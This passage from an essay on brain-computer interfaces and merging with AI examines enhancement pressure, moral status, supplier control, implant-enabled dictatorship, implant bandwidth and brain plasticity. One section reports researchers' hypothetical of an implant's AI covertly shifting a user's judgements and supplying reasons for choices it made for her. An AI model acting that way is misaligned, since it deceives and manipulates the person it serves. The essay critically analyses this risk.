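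Pressure to enhance could also come from governments and parents. Douglas imagines a government that sees how productive enhanced workers are and makes enhancement compulsory. He notes that the belief that primary education made people more productive helped persuade governments to require it. Checketts (2023), a critic of joining AI to BCIs, fears that parents would use implants to give their children an "advantage", and that society would come to treat one way of thinking as the standard and others as defects.

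Defenders can answer that new skills have always put pressure on people who lack them. People who can't read have few good jobs open to them, but that doesn't make it wrong to teach others to read. *The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* quotes and disputes Buchanan's objection to assuming that an enhancement is especially troubling just because it is biomedical. His objection works well for devices that people can take off. Erler and Müller think that, apart from the effect on privacy and freedom of mind, an employer who required staff to wear a headset that tracked attention might be doing nothing worse than requiring them to attend a training course. But a brain implant, unlike a reading lesson or a headset, requires surgery, and an employee can't remove it after work.

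Erler and Müller considered pressure to get invasive implants less of a concern for civilians, for the foreseeable future, than for soldiers, whose superiors can order them to do things an employer could not.

### Whether the enhanced would count for more

Most people think that humans have a higher moral status than rats, meaning that harming a human requires a stronger justification. Many would attribute this difference to mental abilities such as reasoning and planning. If they are right, someone whose mental abilities exceeded other people's by as much as a human's exceed a rat's might have a higher moral status than other people. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, names Nicholas Agar, Jeff McMahan and Buchanan among the philosophers who have raised such concerns. These concerns apply mainly to changes in the mind, since, as *Weak transhumanism* observes,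 being able to run at 100 miles an hour would not give anyone a serious claim to higher status.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan doubted that such a higher status was possible. He treats being a person as a threshold, so everyone with the characteristics that make someone a person has the same moral status, however far they exceed the requirement. Voting works in a similar way, since a professor has no more votes than anyone else.

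Agar disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. He argues that if a status depends on a mental capacity, beings without that capacity can't properly describe it, just as no rat could explain what makes someone a person. People's failure to imagine a higher status is therefore poor evidence that none exists. He thinks one probably exists, because moral concern already rises from objects to animals to persons and may continue upwards. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings who had it.

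This is a lot to infer from a short series. An argument that higher statuses can't be described would also support any number of them, and we would have no way to tell whether an implant had produced one. People who think that status depends on the ability to suffer have even less reason to accept the argument, because a cleverer person doesn't necessarily suffer more. Still, Douglas has argued that Buchanan can't rule out a higher status, though Douglas doubts that the possibility should trouble defenders of enhancement.

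Contrary to Agar, Gray argues that enhancement would lower people's moral status if that status reflects vulnerability, because enhanced people would gain control over their own mental states and become less vulnerable. The argument holds only if they control their own implants. A user whose moods depended on a company's software might be more vulnerable than anyone is now.

Enhanced people could gain higher political standing even if they had the same moral status as everyone else. Douglas points out that societies already exclude children from voting and run institutions too complicated for some adults with cognitive disabilities to take part in. People with far greater abilities might claim the same right to set up a system that ordinary adults couldn't follow. But children get the vote by growing up, while unenhanced adults would have to accept implants to take part. Tests of ability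 also have a bad record in politics. American states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting.

Douglas suggests that enhanced people could also become so different that they no longer sympathised with unenhanced people. In *Moral Enhancement* he argued that the usual social objections have less force against changes that improve people's motives. Nobody has found a way to ensure that a smarter population would want such changes.

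### Who controls the device

All the arguments so far would apply to a drug that made people cleverer. But an implant connected to an AI would need software, repairs and probably a data centre, and whoever supplied these would have some power over the user.

With a faster link, the supplier's hold over the user is similar to a phone company's or a search engine's. The supplier can raise prices, collect data or cut off the service, but the user can still see an answer from the AI and reject it. With an added layer, the hold would be much stronger. In the earlier example, the lawyer's machine component makes a bad clause strike her as wrong. The company that runs it could adjust the software so that clauses favouring its business partners never felt suspicious. She would have no message to check, and her lack of suspicion would feel like her own judgement. Erler and Müller raise a similar concern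 about AI advisers, which a company might program to steer users towards its own interests.

Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) suggest that if a device can also learn, its AI might find patterns of stimulation that shift a user's moral judgements, political attitudes or taste in products. It might also learn which explanations she finds convincing and help her think of reasons for choices it had made for her. They call this the risk of "being gaslighted" by one's own device.

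Lyreskog and colleagues describe a hypothetical woman, Alice, whose implant detects signs of depression and treats them without telling her. She becomes happier, but she notices that something is wrong and no longer feels like herself. They favour defining a violation of mental integrity as an intervention that bypasses a person's reasoning in ways that reliably make her feel estranged from her own mind. That definition covers Alice's case, but it would miss a device that changed her politics so smoothly that she felt no estrangement. A rule against hidden influence would protect her better if it applied whether or not she noticed the influence.

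No existing implant can do this. Electrodes can affect mood, and Lyreskog and colleagues describe a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who became manic when his stimulator was on and was disabled and depressed when it was off. But crudely changing someone's mood is far from giving them a particular opinion. A nearer danger is that companies would own or share their users' brain data, and Lyreskog and colleagues find no clear guidelines on who owns it. Another, which Erler and Müller note, is that hackers might steal the data, take over a machine that the implant controls or, if the device can write to the brain, interfere with the signals it sends there.

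### A dictatorship that lasts

A government could make a company hand over its users' data, or take control of the devices itself. Rafferty (2021) argues that this could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictatorships often fall because people hide their disloyalty until they can act on it. BCIs that read attitudes would expose these people earlier, and BCIs that write to the brain could punish a disloyal thought with pain or stop people from feeling anger at the state. The regime would then have little to fear from rebellion or a coup, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion.

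Rafferty also argues that over centuries every country would become a dictatorship, because democracies would still collapse occasionally and dictatorships equipped with BCIs would never become free again.

A simple model makes the assumptions clearer. Suppose that in each century a share d of free countries become dictatorships and a share r of dictatorships become free. The proportion of free countries eventually settles at

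r / (r + d)

If both shares are 10 per cent, half of all countries end up free. If implants cut r to 1 per cent, only 9 per cent do, and if r is zero, none do. Most countries would therefore end up unfree even if Rafferty's dictatorships eventually fell, as long as they fell much less often than democracies.

But d could change too. A free country might use the same technology to protect itself, for instance by checking that its generals meant their oath to the constitution. If d also fell to 1 per cent, half of all countries would again end up free. But reading soldiers' minds to defend democracy would itself be dangerous, because the next government would inherit the equipment.

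An earlier version of the argument, Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, estimated the danger over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities:

- 70 per cent that suitable devices will exist and become popular
- 30 per cent that some countries will use them to control their people
- 5 per cent that such rule will spread across the world
- 90 per cent that it will reach everyone
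- 90 per cent that it will then last indefinitely

The result is about 0.85 per cent. Rafferty called these values conservative, but the first, a 70 per cent chance of suitable devices, looks high. The 2021 paper cites a survey in which 86 per cent of BCI researchers expected the technology to reach the market in the near future, but a device that can detect disloyalty would have to be far more advanced than one that can be sold. If the chance were 7 per cent instead of 70, the estimate would fall to less than 0.1 per cent.

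Reading political opinions would also be much harder than reading attempted hand movements. Calibrating a decoder relies on the user's cooperation, and a dissident would have good reason to mislead it. If each brain represents ideas in its own way, as Bostrom noted, a decoder trained on loyal volunteers might not work on anyone else. A state with capable AI could search messages and camera footage without operating on anyone. Implants would add most to its power if people had already bought them for other reasons, which is how Rafferty expects them to spread.

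Rafferty considers several defences and finds none reliable. Governments could ban implants for healthy people, but they tend to relax such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer good wearable devices that only read brain signals, but these might make customers want more powerful ones. Opponents of a regime could disable implants with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. Rafferty describes such a pulse as a way to free users. That would be true for someone whose implant only enforced obedience, but anyone who relied on an added layer to think would lose part of their mind.

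## How much information an implant can carry

Supporters of merging and critics who fear it both expect implants to carry far more information than they do today. Musk wants people to send their thoughts faster than they can speak, and the dictators in Rafferty's scenario would need implants that can read political attitudes. So far, brain implants have read attempted movements and speech, and have produced sensations of touch, spots of light and simple shapes made of those spots.

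### Measuring a cursor in bits

The usual test of cursor control uses a grid. One square lights up, the participant moves the cursor there and selects it, and then another square lights up. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored the test like this:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

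N is the number of targets. The logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one of them, and the formula uses N − 1 because one key on a real keyboard would have to be a backspace. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because a typist would have to make another selection to delete it. With eight targets and one net correct selection a second, the score is log₂(7), or 2.8 bits per second.

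Neuralink's version of the game, Webgrid, can have 35 rows and 35 columns, which makes 1,225 targets. Someone who makes 65 correct selections and 5 wrong ones in a minute has a net rate of one a second, and scores

log₂(1,224) × 1 ≈ 10.3 bits per second

At the same pace on a grid of 36 squares, the score would be 5.1. Smaller targets are harder to hit, so the bigger grid should score somewhat higher, but scores from different grids are only roughly comparable. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* says its scores also depend on the number of click types, such as left and right clicks, which the academic formula does not include.

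The computer chooses every target, so the score measures how quickly and precisely a person can point, not how quickly they think of things to say.

Text has to be converted to bits differently, because English is partly predictable. A reader who sees "the cat sat on the m" learns little from the next letter. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character for a reader who knows the preceding text. Typing tests usually count five characters to a word, including the space, so 40 words a minute is 200 characters a minute, or about 3.3 bits per second.

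Speech research gives a higher figure. Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. Live in the Future, a technology site, pairs that rate with a conversational speed of roughly 160 words a minute. Forty words a minute is a quarter of that speed, or about 10 bits per second. The two figures differ mainly because Coupé and colleagues accounted only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while Shannon's readers could use everything that came before. Forty words a minute therefore carries somewhere between 3 and 10 bits per second, depending on how much the listener could have guessed.

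### What implants have read

In 2017 Pandarinath and colleagues tested three people with paralysis on a grid of 36 targets. The participants averaged 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second. The previous best for a person with paralysis using a brain-computer interface was 0.93. Neuralink (2024) reported that Noland Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and 8.0 later, while its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

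In January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, the company said that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants had reached that range. One of them, Nick Wray, passed 10 in his first week. But these participants are the best performers. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table maintained by fans of Musk's companies, lists personal records for only six participants, ranging from 4.93 to 10.39 bits per second.

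Neuralink announced a new record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026. On a grid of 1,225 targets with one click type, that would take about 66 net correct selections a minute. The company had trained its decoders on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that three people beat the old record of 10.39. Some participants cut their calibration from about ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In its announcement, Neuralink said the score exceeded "the performance of most able-bodied people", but nobody has independently checked this. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the best score at Neuralink on a 1,225-target grid as 17.1 bits per second, presumably by someone using a mouse.

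All of Neuralink's figures come from the company itself. PYMNTS (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Neuralink had submitted its first human study, covering three patients, to a medical journal.

Surface electrodes have reached lower information rates. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* describes one participant who reached at most 4.15 bits per second on a grid of 255 targets.

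Typing is a more natural task than chasing lit squares. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis attempted the finger movements they would make on an ordinary keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster one, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Neuralink says its participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

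Speech is faster still. In 2023 a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute through an implant at Stanford University, but speech decoders that year got about one word in four wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use*. The best-documented results since then come from Casey Harrell, another person with ALS, who tries to speak while electrodes record from the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. By 2024 his implant got 97.5 per cent of words right.

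Harrell then used the system at home for almost two years. He spent more than 3,800 hours on conversations, video calls and messages, and averaged 56 words a minute. In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got over 99 per cent of words right. It was less accurate in everyday use. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and corrected another 13 per cent himself. UC Davis Health (2026), the hospital behind the study, gives a single figure of 92 per cent, which seems to combine the two.

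Neuralink claims a higher speed. On 28 October 2026 it published preliminary results from a single participant with ALS, who in the first week of use reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, also from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

The table converts these speeds into bits, using Shannon's estimate for the lower figure and the speech estimate for the higher one. The conversion does not adjust for errors, and it counts every word as the person's even though the decoder's language model supplies part of the text.

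| Task | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger typing, academic trial | 22 | 2 to 5 |
| Imagined finger typing, Neuralink's figure | 40 | 3 to 10 |
| Attempted speech, Harrell's average at home | 56 | 5 to 14 |
| Speech, one Neuralink participant | 75 | 6 to 18 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 to 39 |

The best implant is therefore about half as fast as a healthy person talking, which is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak.

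Most of these systems decode attempted speech, in which the person tries to move the lips and tongue. Imagined speech, with no attempt to move, would be less tiring but produces weaker signals. One Neuralink participant, Kenneth Shock, trained the decoder by speaking aloud, then by mouthing words silently, and finally by only imagining them, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. In a video, the system then produced the words "I love you" in a copy of his old voice. Shock still has to form the words deliberately, and the Russian technology site iXBT notes that the implant does not pick up his passing thoughts or memories. In a 2025 study in the journal *Cell*, Kunz and colleagues decoded imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got at most about 74 per cent of words right.

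### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims that its implant has exceeded 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says these rates are 10 to 20 times higher than those in BrainGate and Neuralink trials.

In the experiment, researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and used a decoder to predict which tones each animal had heard. They then calculated how much information the predictions contained about the tones. For a text demonstration, they assigned five tones to each letter, so that a stream of tones could be read as text.

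The information in Paradromics' sheep test came from a loudspeaker, and the sheep only had to hear it. The result is good evidence that the hardware can pick up detailed signals quickly, which the company needed to know before operating on people. But comparing it with Neuralink's cursor scores is misleading, because a person playing Webgrid has to find each target, move to it and decide when to click. The sheep controlled nothing and made no decisions, so the test cannot show how fast anyone could send their own messages through the device.

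### What implants have written

The most successful implants that send information to the brain are cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve and let many deaf people understand speech. They supply sound, which the brain interprets in the usual way. Among implants that restore sight, the clearest success so far is PRIMA, an eye implant from the American company Science Corporation. It is a chip two millimetres across, with 378 pixels that turn light into electric current. A surgeon places it under the retina of someone who has lost central vision to macular degeneration, a disease that destroys the retina's light-sensing cells. A camera on glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip then stimulates retinal cells that still work, and these pass the signal to the brain.

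In October 2025 Holz and colleagues reported a trial with 38 participants in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 gained at least the equivalent of ten letters on an eye chart, with help from the glasses' zoom. The participants could read letters and words again, in black and white and within a small patch of their vision. Nineteen of the 38 had serious adverse events, most of them within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early ones cleared up.

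Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a healthy human retina sends roughly 10 million bits per second. They recorded from guinea pig retinas and scaled up to the million or so nerve fibres that leave a human eye. If each of PRIMA's 378 pixels could switch on or off independently 30 times a second, the implant would carry 378 × 30 = 11,340 bits per second, or about a nine-hundredth of the retina's rate. The real figure must be lower, because current from one pixel spreads to cells near its neighbours.

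PRIMA also relies on the remaining layers of the retina to do much of the image processing and send the result down the optic nerve in a form the brain can already interpret. An implant in the visual cortex bypasses this processing. In a 2021 study by Fernández and colleagues, a blind woman had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months and could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) got better results by stimulating electrodes in sequence, as if tracing a letter on the palm of a hand. Blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. Even if each shape could have been any of the 26 letters, that would be less than 7 bits per second.

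Neuralink plans a cortical vision implant called Blindsight. In January 2026 Musk said the company was ready to begin human trials once regulators approved them, according to Tesla North. He expected the first version to give low-resolution vision, comparable to early Atari video games, and later versions to surpass natural sight. ElonX listed no Blindsight recipients as of early 2026.

Writing information into the brain is therefore even further from what merging would require than reading information out of it. Nobody has written the meaning of a sentence into a brain, and people who have seen letters through implants took them in more slowly than sighted people read print.

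### The claim that people run at ten bits per second

A better implant may not help much if people have little more to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argued this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2025). They compared activities as different as typing, memory tasks and video games, and found that people performed nearly all of them at about 10 bits per second. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

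Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the smaller number is the rate at which a person chooses between outcomes that matter to the task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder adds no information. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, which by Shannon's estimate is about 10 bits per second.

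If that is a limit on thought itself, an implant can make communication easier and more reliable but cannot speed it up much for healthy people. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that a telephone might serve Musk as well as an implant. They also proposed giving a blind person a spoken description of the scene instead of a visual implant, and letting a paralysed person steer a robotic suit with a few words.

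The cursor records appear to fit this account. Arbaugh scored 9.51 bits per second after most of his electrodes had stopped working, and the best score by any Neuralink participant is less than a fifth higher. Users might be approaching a human limit, but the game also slows them down because players, including those using a mouse, need time to find each lit square and react to it.

Critics reply that Zheng and Meister leave out most of what the brain does. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski made this objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, pointing to the constant work of controlling the body. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* offers a calculation. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each one 10 possible positions, and samples them 10 times a second:

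14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This overstates the case because it treats every joint as independent of the others and every tenth of a second as independent of the last. A knee that is half bent now will probably be nearly half bent a tenth of a second later, so someone walking across a room is not making 140 separate choices a second. Still, the company has a point, since a dancer or a pianist controls many things at once. An implant that restored such movement would need to read more than the dancer's decision to turn left.

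Paradromics, which promotes high data rates, also argues that people want more from an implant than getting tasks done. For example, hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. This is a strong argument for better vision implants, because a blind person might reasonably want to see the canyon. It gives little support to Musk's argument, which is about how quickly people can tell a machine what they want.

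Jiang accepts much of Zheng and Meister's account but warns against reading it as a proven upper limit, because all their measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the head without ever reaching the hands. How large it is remains an open question, though Jiang doubts that it is vast. To turn the next side of a Rubik's cube, a skilled solver makes one simple choice, and practised movements, touch and the cube's own mechanism take care of the rest, so slow choices can still produce rich behaviour.

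Jiang also distinguishes what a device can decode from what a person means to say. A more powerful implant might pick up three words that someone was considering, a flash of irritation, and a movement they decided against. To send a message, the user would still have to choose a word and confirm it, which takes time however many electrodes the implant has.

This argument applies most strongly to a faster link, because an added layer could in principle use the brain's much larger unconscious traffic without waiting for deliberate messages. More bandwidth would not ensure that the rest of the brain could make sense of what such a layer sent back.

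### How fast the hardware is growing

Musk expects the number of electrodes to rise dramatically. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second in the years to come, and perhaps a million bits per second within five years. On 30 October 2026, he wrote that in a few years output would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing.

Neuralink's cursor scores have risen more slowly than that, from 8.0 bits per second in May 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026, which is half a doubling in 29 months. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, they would have to double more than 16 times in 34 months, or about once every two months. Webgrid could never register such a score, and Musk may have meant the raw data rate. But that rate only measures how much the device records, and his argument depends on people expressing more.

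In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected studies from the previous five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. If a good human implant now records 1,000 neurons, reaching a million at that rate would take ten doublings, or 74 years. Reaching all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take about 26 doublings, or 195 years.

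Trends like this can break. In 2021 Demas and colleagues far exceeded the old trend by using a microscope to record up to a million neurons in a mouse. They had to give the mouse a glass window in its skull and make its neurons glow when active, and the method was too slow to separate individual spikes. Merge Labs hopes ultrasound and reporter proteins will bring a similar jump to people. Without such a jump, the gains may be modest even if electrode counts keep doubling, given the logarithmic curve the BrainGate researchers found.

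### A test of whether the channel is the bottleneck

The channel clearly limits how fast Harrell can communicate, since he could talk faster before he became ill. The dispute is about people who can already speak, such as Arbaugh, whose injury left his voice intact. A trial could therefore compare an implant with natural speech in the same person.

The participant would need something of her own to communicate. Suppose researchers show her one of 1,024 similar rooms, hide it, and ask her to convey it so that a partner can pick it out. A correct choice carries 10 bits. If she needs 20 seconds to describe the room aloud, she sends half a bit per second. If she can convey it in 4 seconds by picturing the room while an implant reads her visual cortex, she sends 2.5 bits per second. She should also confirm that the reconstructed picture matches the one she had in mind, so that the measurement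 counts only what she meant. Any AI that fills in missing details would have to help equally with speech and with the implant.

*BCI for an AI world* argues that words convey only part of what someone designing a house has in mind, and a fivefold advantage would support that argument. To show that the channel had limited her in general, the advantage would have to appear in many tasks, including ones that required her to make decisions, and grow as researchers switched on more electrodes. If her rate instead levelled off near that of speech while the decoder kept recovering more of her neural activity, the limit would more likely be in how she forms and chooses her thoughts.

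There is already slight evidence for the second outcome. A woman with ALS in the 2017 trial typed 31.6 correct characters a minute when copying set sentences, but 24.4 when composing her own answers on the same keyboard. Even at about five words a minute, having to think of the words seemed to slow her down. However, the researchers also asked her to keep her hands as still as possible while composing, which may have contributed to the difference. A trial with a faster implant could repeat the comparison under equal conditions. If thought is the bottleneck, the gap between copying and composing should widen as the implant improves.

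## Whether a brain can take in a machine's thinking

Even with enough bandwidth, an added layer would fail if the rest of the brain could not use its signals. Whether a brain could learn to use them depends on how its parts fit together and how much they can still change in an adult.

### Parts that evolved to fit one another

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a small genetic change could make people much cleverer without harming them in other ways, it would probably have spread already, so an easy improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback.

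He later developed this into a claim that the parts of the brain evolved together and each depends on the others working as they always have, so improving one part may disrupt several others. One of his examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. People who have it are often talkative and unusually friendly to strangers, but struggle with shapes and arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the front is not, so signals from the front prevail more often than they should. The comparison with implants is loose, because the missing genes affect the whole body from conception, whereas an implant is added to a brain that has already developed, and a doctor can switch it off.

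Yudkowsky also expected changes to become riskier as they accumulated, because each takes the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved. As an invented example, suppose someone has ten modifications and the first carries a 5 per cent risk of serious harm. If the risk stays the same, her chance of getting through all ten unharmed is about 60 per cent. If it rises by five percentage points each time, reaching 50 per cent for the tenth, her chance is about 3 per cent. Being able to undo a bad change would greatly improve her odds, at least until her brain had come to depend on the device.

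In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky compared enhancing a brain with enlarging a bird. He asked whether it would be easier to build a Boeing 747 from scratch or to enlarge a living bird in stages until it was as big and fast as a 747, without killing it or making it very uncomfortable. He thought the aeroplane would be easier, though he did not claim that enlarging the bird was impossible. The comparison with a horse made a similar point about which technology would come first. The comparison with a bird adds a reason, since the bird has to remain a working animal at every stage.

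Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg start from a similar idea in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They recommend that anyone who wants to change a feature of the human body first consider why the body has it. But they also list reasons an enhancement could still work: conditions may have changed since the feature evolved, people may value things that do not help them reproduce, and evolution could not produce some designs. The first and third reasons could apply to an implant. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which made sense when food was scarce, and evolution had no way to grow a silicon chip. This is a good answer to the claim that extra computing power must have a hidden biological drawback, but it does not show that the cortex could use the extra power.

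The difficulty also depends on the alternative. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that modifying a normal brain is easier and safer than building a software copy of one, because the modified brain already works. But an AI doesn't have to reproduce a brain's workings as a copy does, and can be built in any way that gets results. Yudkowsky does not now think enhancement is hopeless. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that it seems possible to them after talking to a number of biotechnology researchers, and they have in mind people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. The structural argument is much weaker against a change of that size than against turning a person into a superintelligence.

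### Every brain has its own code

Bostrom's point that each brain represents ideas in its own way applies to knowledge from a machine as well as from another person. He also thinks the brain probably spreads the meaning of a single idea across many neurons. To copy knowledge of contract law into a lawyer's cortex, a device would have to find the patterns that stand for "breach" and "remedy" in her particular brain, then change the connections between them without disrupting whatever else those neurons do.

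Brain scans give this idea some support. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built a decoder that could produce the gist of a story from scans of someone hearing it. To train it, each participant had to listen to stories in a scanner for 16 hours, and decoders trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance.

But separate codes can have enough in common to allow translation. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and used their responses to match patterns in one brain with patterns in another. A program trained on other people's scans could then identify what someone was looking at about as well as a program trained on that person's own. Both studies only read from the brain, and a scanner averages over many thousands of neurons. Writing a new idea into the right connections would be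 far harder.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch would like implants that let people learn new facts and skills without trying, and has called for a crash programme to develop them. Yet according to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, he once said that the neural code was almost certainly not as "simple and as universal as the genetic code". The sounds in words change within a tiny fraction of a second, for example, while smells come and go slowly, so hearing and smell need different codes. Koch also said brains are "amazingly adaptive" and may invent new codes when they need them. If so, the brain could learn to interpret a machine's signals, and engineers might not have to work out the neural code.

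### An artificial extension of the cortex

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, developed that hope into the most detailed proposal for an added layer. Their "exocortex" would be an artificial piece of cortex, connected to the brain as closely as the brain's own parts are to each other. The brain and the device would learn to communicate through shared experience, without anyone copying knowledge into place.

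The proposal depends on three assumptions:

- Most areas of the cortex use versions of the same basic method to process information, so engineers would not have to study hundreds of different ones.
- Scientists already understand this method, and how it produces attention, well enough to design a compatible device.
- The cortex has a built-in ability to transfer information from one area to another, so some of its work could gradually move to the device.

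Some evidence supports the first assumption. When surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the hearing area in young animals, that area developed visual responses. Mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment learned to see more colours. In adult humans, a camera can send images to a grid of electrodes on the tongue, and the initial tickle can come to feel like seeing.

However, the first two examples involve brains that grew up with the new input. Sotala and Valpola accept that areas of the adult brain lose much of their plasticity, the capacity to change with experience. An adult who loses the brain area for colour vision may stay colour-blind, whereas a small child would probably recover. Sotala and Valpola suggest giving the exocortex new areas that could still specialise. That would keep the artificial part flexible, but it would not restore plasticity to the adult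 brain.

The second assumption relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Suppose someone sees a dim shape that could be a dog or a bush. Some neurons in the visual cortex favour the dog and others the bush. If the hearing area has just picked up a bark, its signals help the dog interpretation win, and that interpretation spreads until many areas represent the same thing. An exocortex would become part of this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for the brain and the exocortex to influence which interpretation wins in the other. This is the most useful part of the proposal because researchers could test it. Computer models built on the theory have reproduced many features of attention, but that is some way from explaining how the cortex plans a journey or understands a sentence.

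The evidence for the third assumption comes from how the brain stores memories and from a case of slow brain damage. New long-term memories depend at first on the hippocampus and later rely more on the cortex, and people do not notice the shift. Sotala and Valpola therefore expect that having an exocortex do some of one's thinking "would not feel like anything in particular". They also cite a 2007 report in *The Lancet* about a French civil servant in his forties. Fluid filled much of his skull and his IQ was 75, yet he had a job and a family. His case shows how much a brain can adapt to slow change, but the condition began in infancy, and the fluid may have compressed much of the tissue rather than destroyed it.

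An exocortex would also need a huge number of connections. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, contains 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. Implants of the time had far fewer, but the two considered closing the gap "merely" a matter of scaling up and improving existing techniques. Neuralink's implant would still need about a thousand times as many electrodes to reach a million, and nearly 200,000 times as many to match the corpus callosum.

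They estimated that brain and device would take at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. They admitted that their argument skipped many details, that leaving the brain altogether would also require replacing regions outside the cortex, and that nobody knew how to merge minds so that the result stayed sane.

### What monkeys learned, and how quickly

Experimenters can use brain-computer interfaces to test directly how readily a brain learns unfamiliar patterns of activity, because they decide what each pattern does. They usually study monkeys that move a cursor with signals from the motor cortex.

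The firing rates of neurons in this brain region do not vary independently. If two neurons always speed up and slow down together, plotting one's firing rate against the other's gives points along a line, although in principle they could fall anywhere on the graph. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of research on movement control in monkeys, explains that the combined activity of larger groups of neurons is similarly limited during ordinary movements to a small set of the patterns that are theoretically possible. Researchers call this set the "neural manifold", and it seems to determine which new skills are easy to learn.

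Patrick Sadtler and colleagues tested this in 2014. They recorded about 90 signals from each monkey's motor cortex and found that around ten shared patterns accounted for most of the coordinated activity. Their decoder worked in two steps:

z = B × r, then v = W × z

Here r is the list of firing rates, z gives the strength of each of the ten patterns, and v is the cursor's velocity. B and W are tables of weights. After a monkey had learned to use the cursor, the researchers scrambled one of the two steps.

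When the researchers scrambled W, the monkey could regain control with patterns it already produced. A pattern that used to move the cursor up might now move it right, so the monkey had to learn to produce it at a different moment. When they scrambled B, the decoder responded to combinations of neurons whose activity did not normally vary together, so the monkey had to produce new patterns. The monkeys learned the first kind of mapping within hours but made much less progress with the second in the same time. The researchers had chosen mappings that were about equally hard at the outset, so initial difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

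In 2018 Matthew Golub and colleagues found that when the monkeys learned quickly and successfully, they did so by reusing almost the same repertoire of brain activity patterns and attaching them to different intended movements.

These limits may come from the circuit's wiring. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a simulated network that made bigger errors when its activity had to leave the manifold than when it changed within it. However, *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that laboratory tasks are usually simple, which could make brain activity look simpler than it is. For example, a monkey moving a cursor around a flat screen may need only a few patterns of activity.

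More practice also helps. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to learn mappings outside the manifold and introduced the changes in steps. The monkeys developed new patterns of neural activity and used them to control the cursor. This suggests that Sadtler's result reflects a limit on what a brain can learn in a day.

In 2025, Oby and colleagues found a limit that was harder to overcome. Activity in the motor cortex normally moves through a series of patterns in a characteristic order. The researchers showed the monkeys the path of this activity through the cursor and rewarded them for changing it. In one task, the monkeys had to run the usual sequence backwards. They couldn't, even though they could already produce each pattern in it. The experiment did not test whether weeks of gradual training would have helped.

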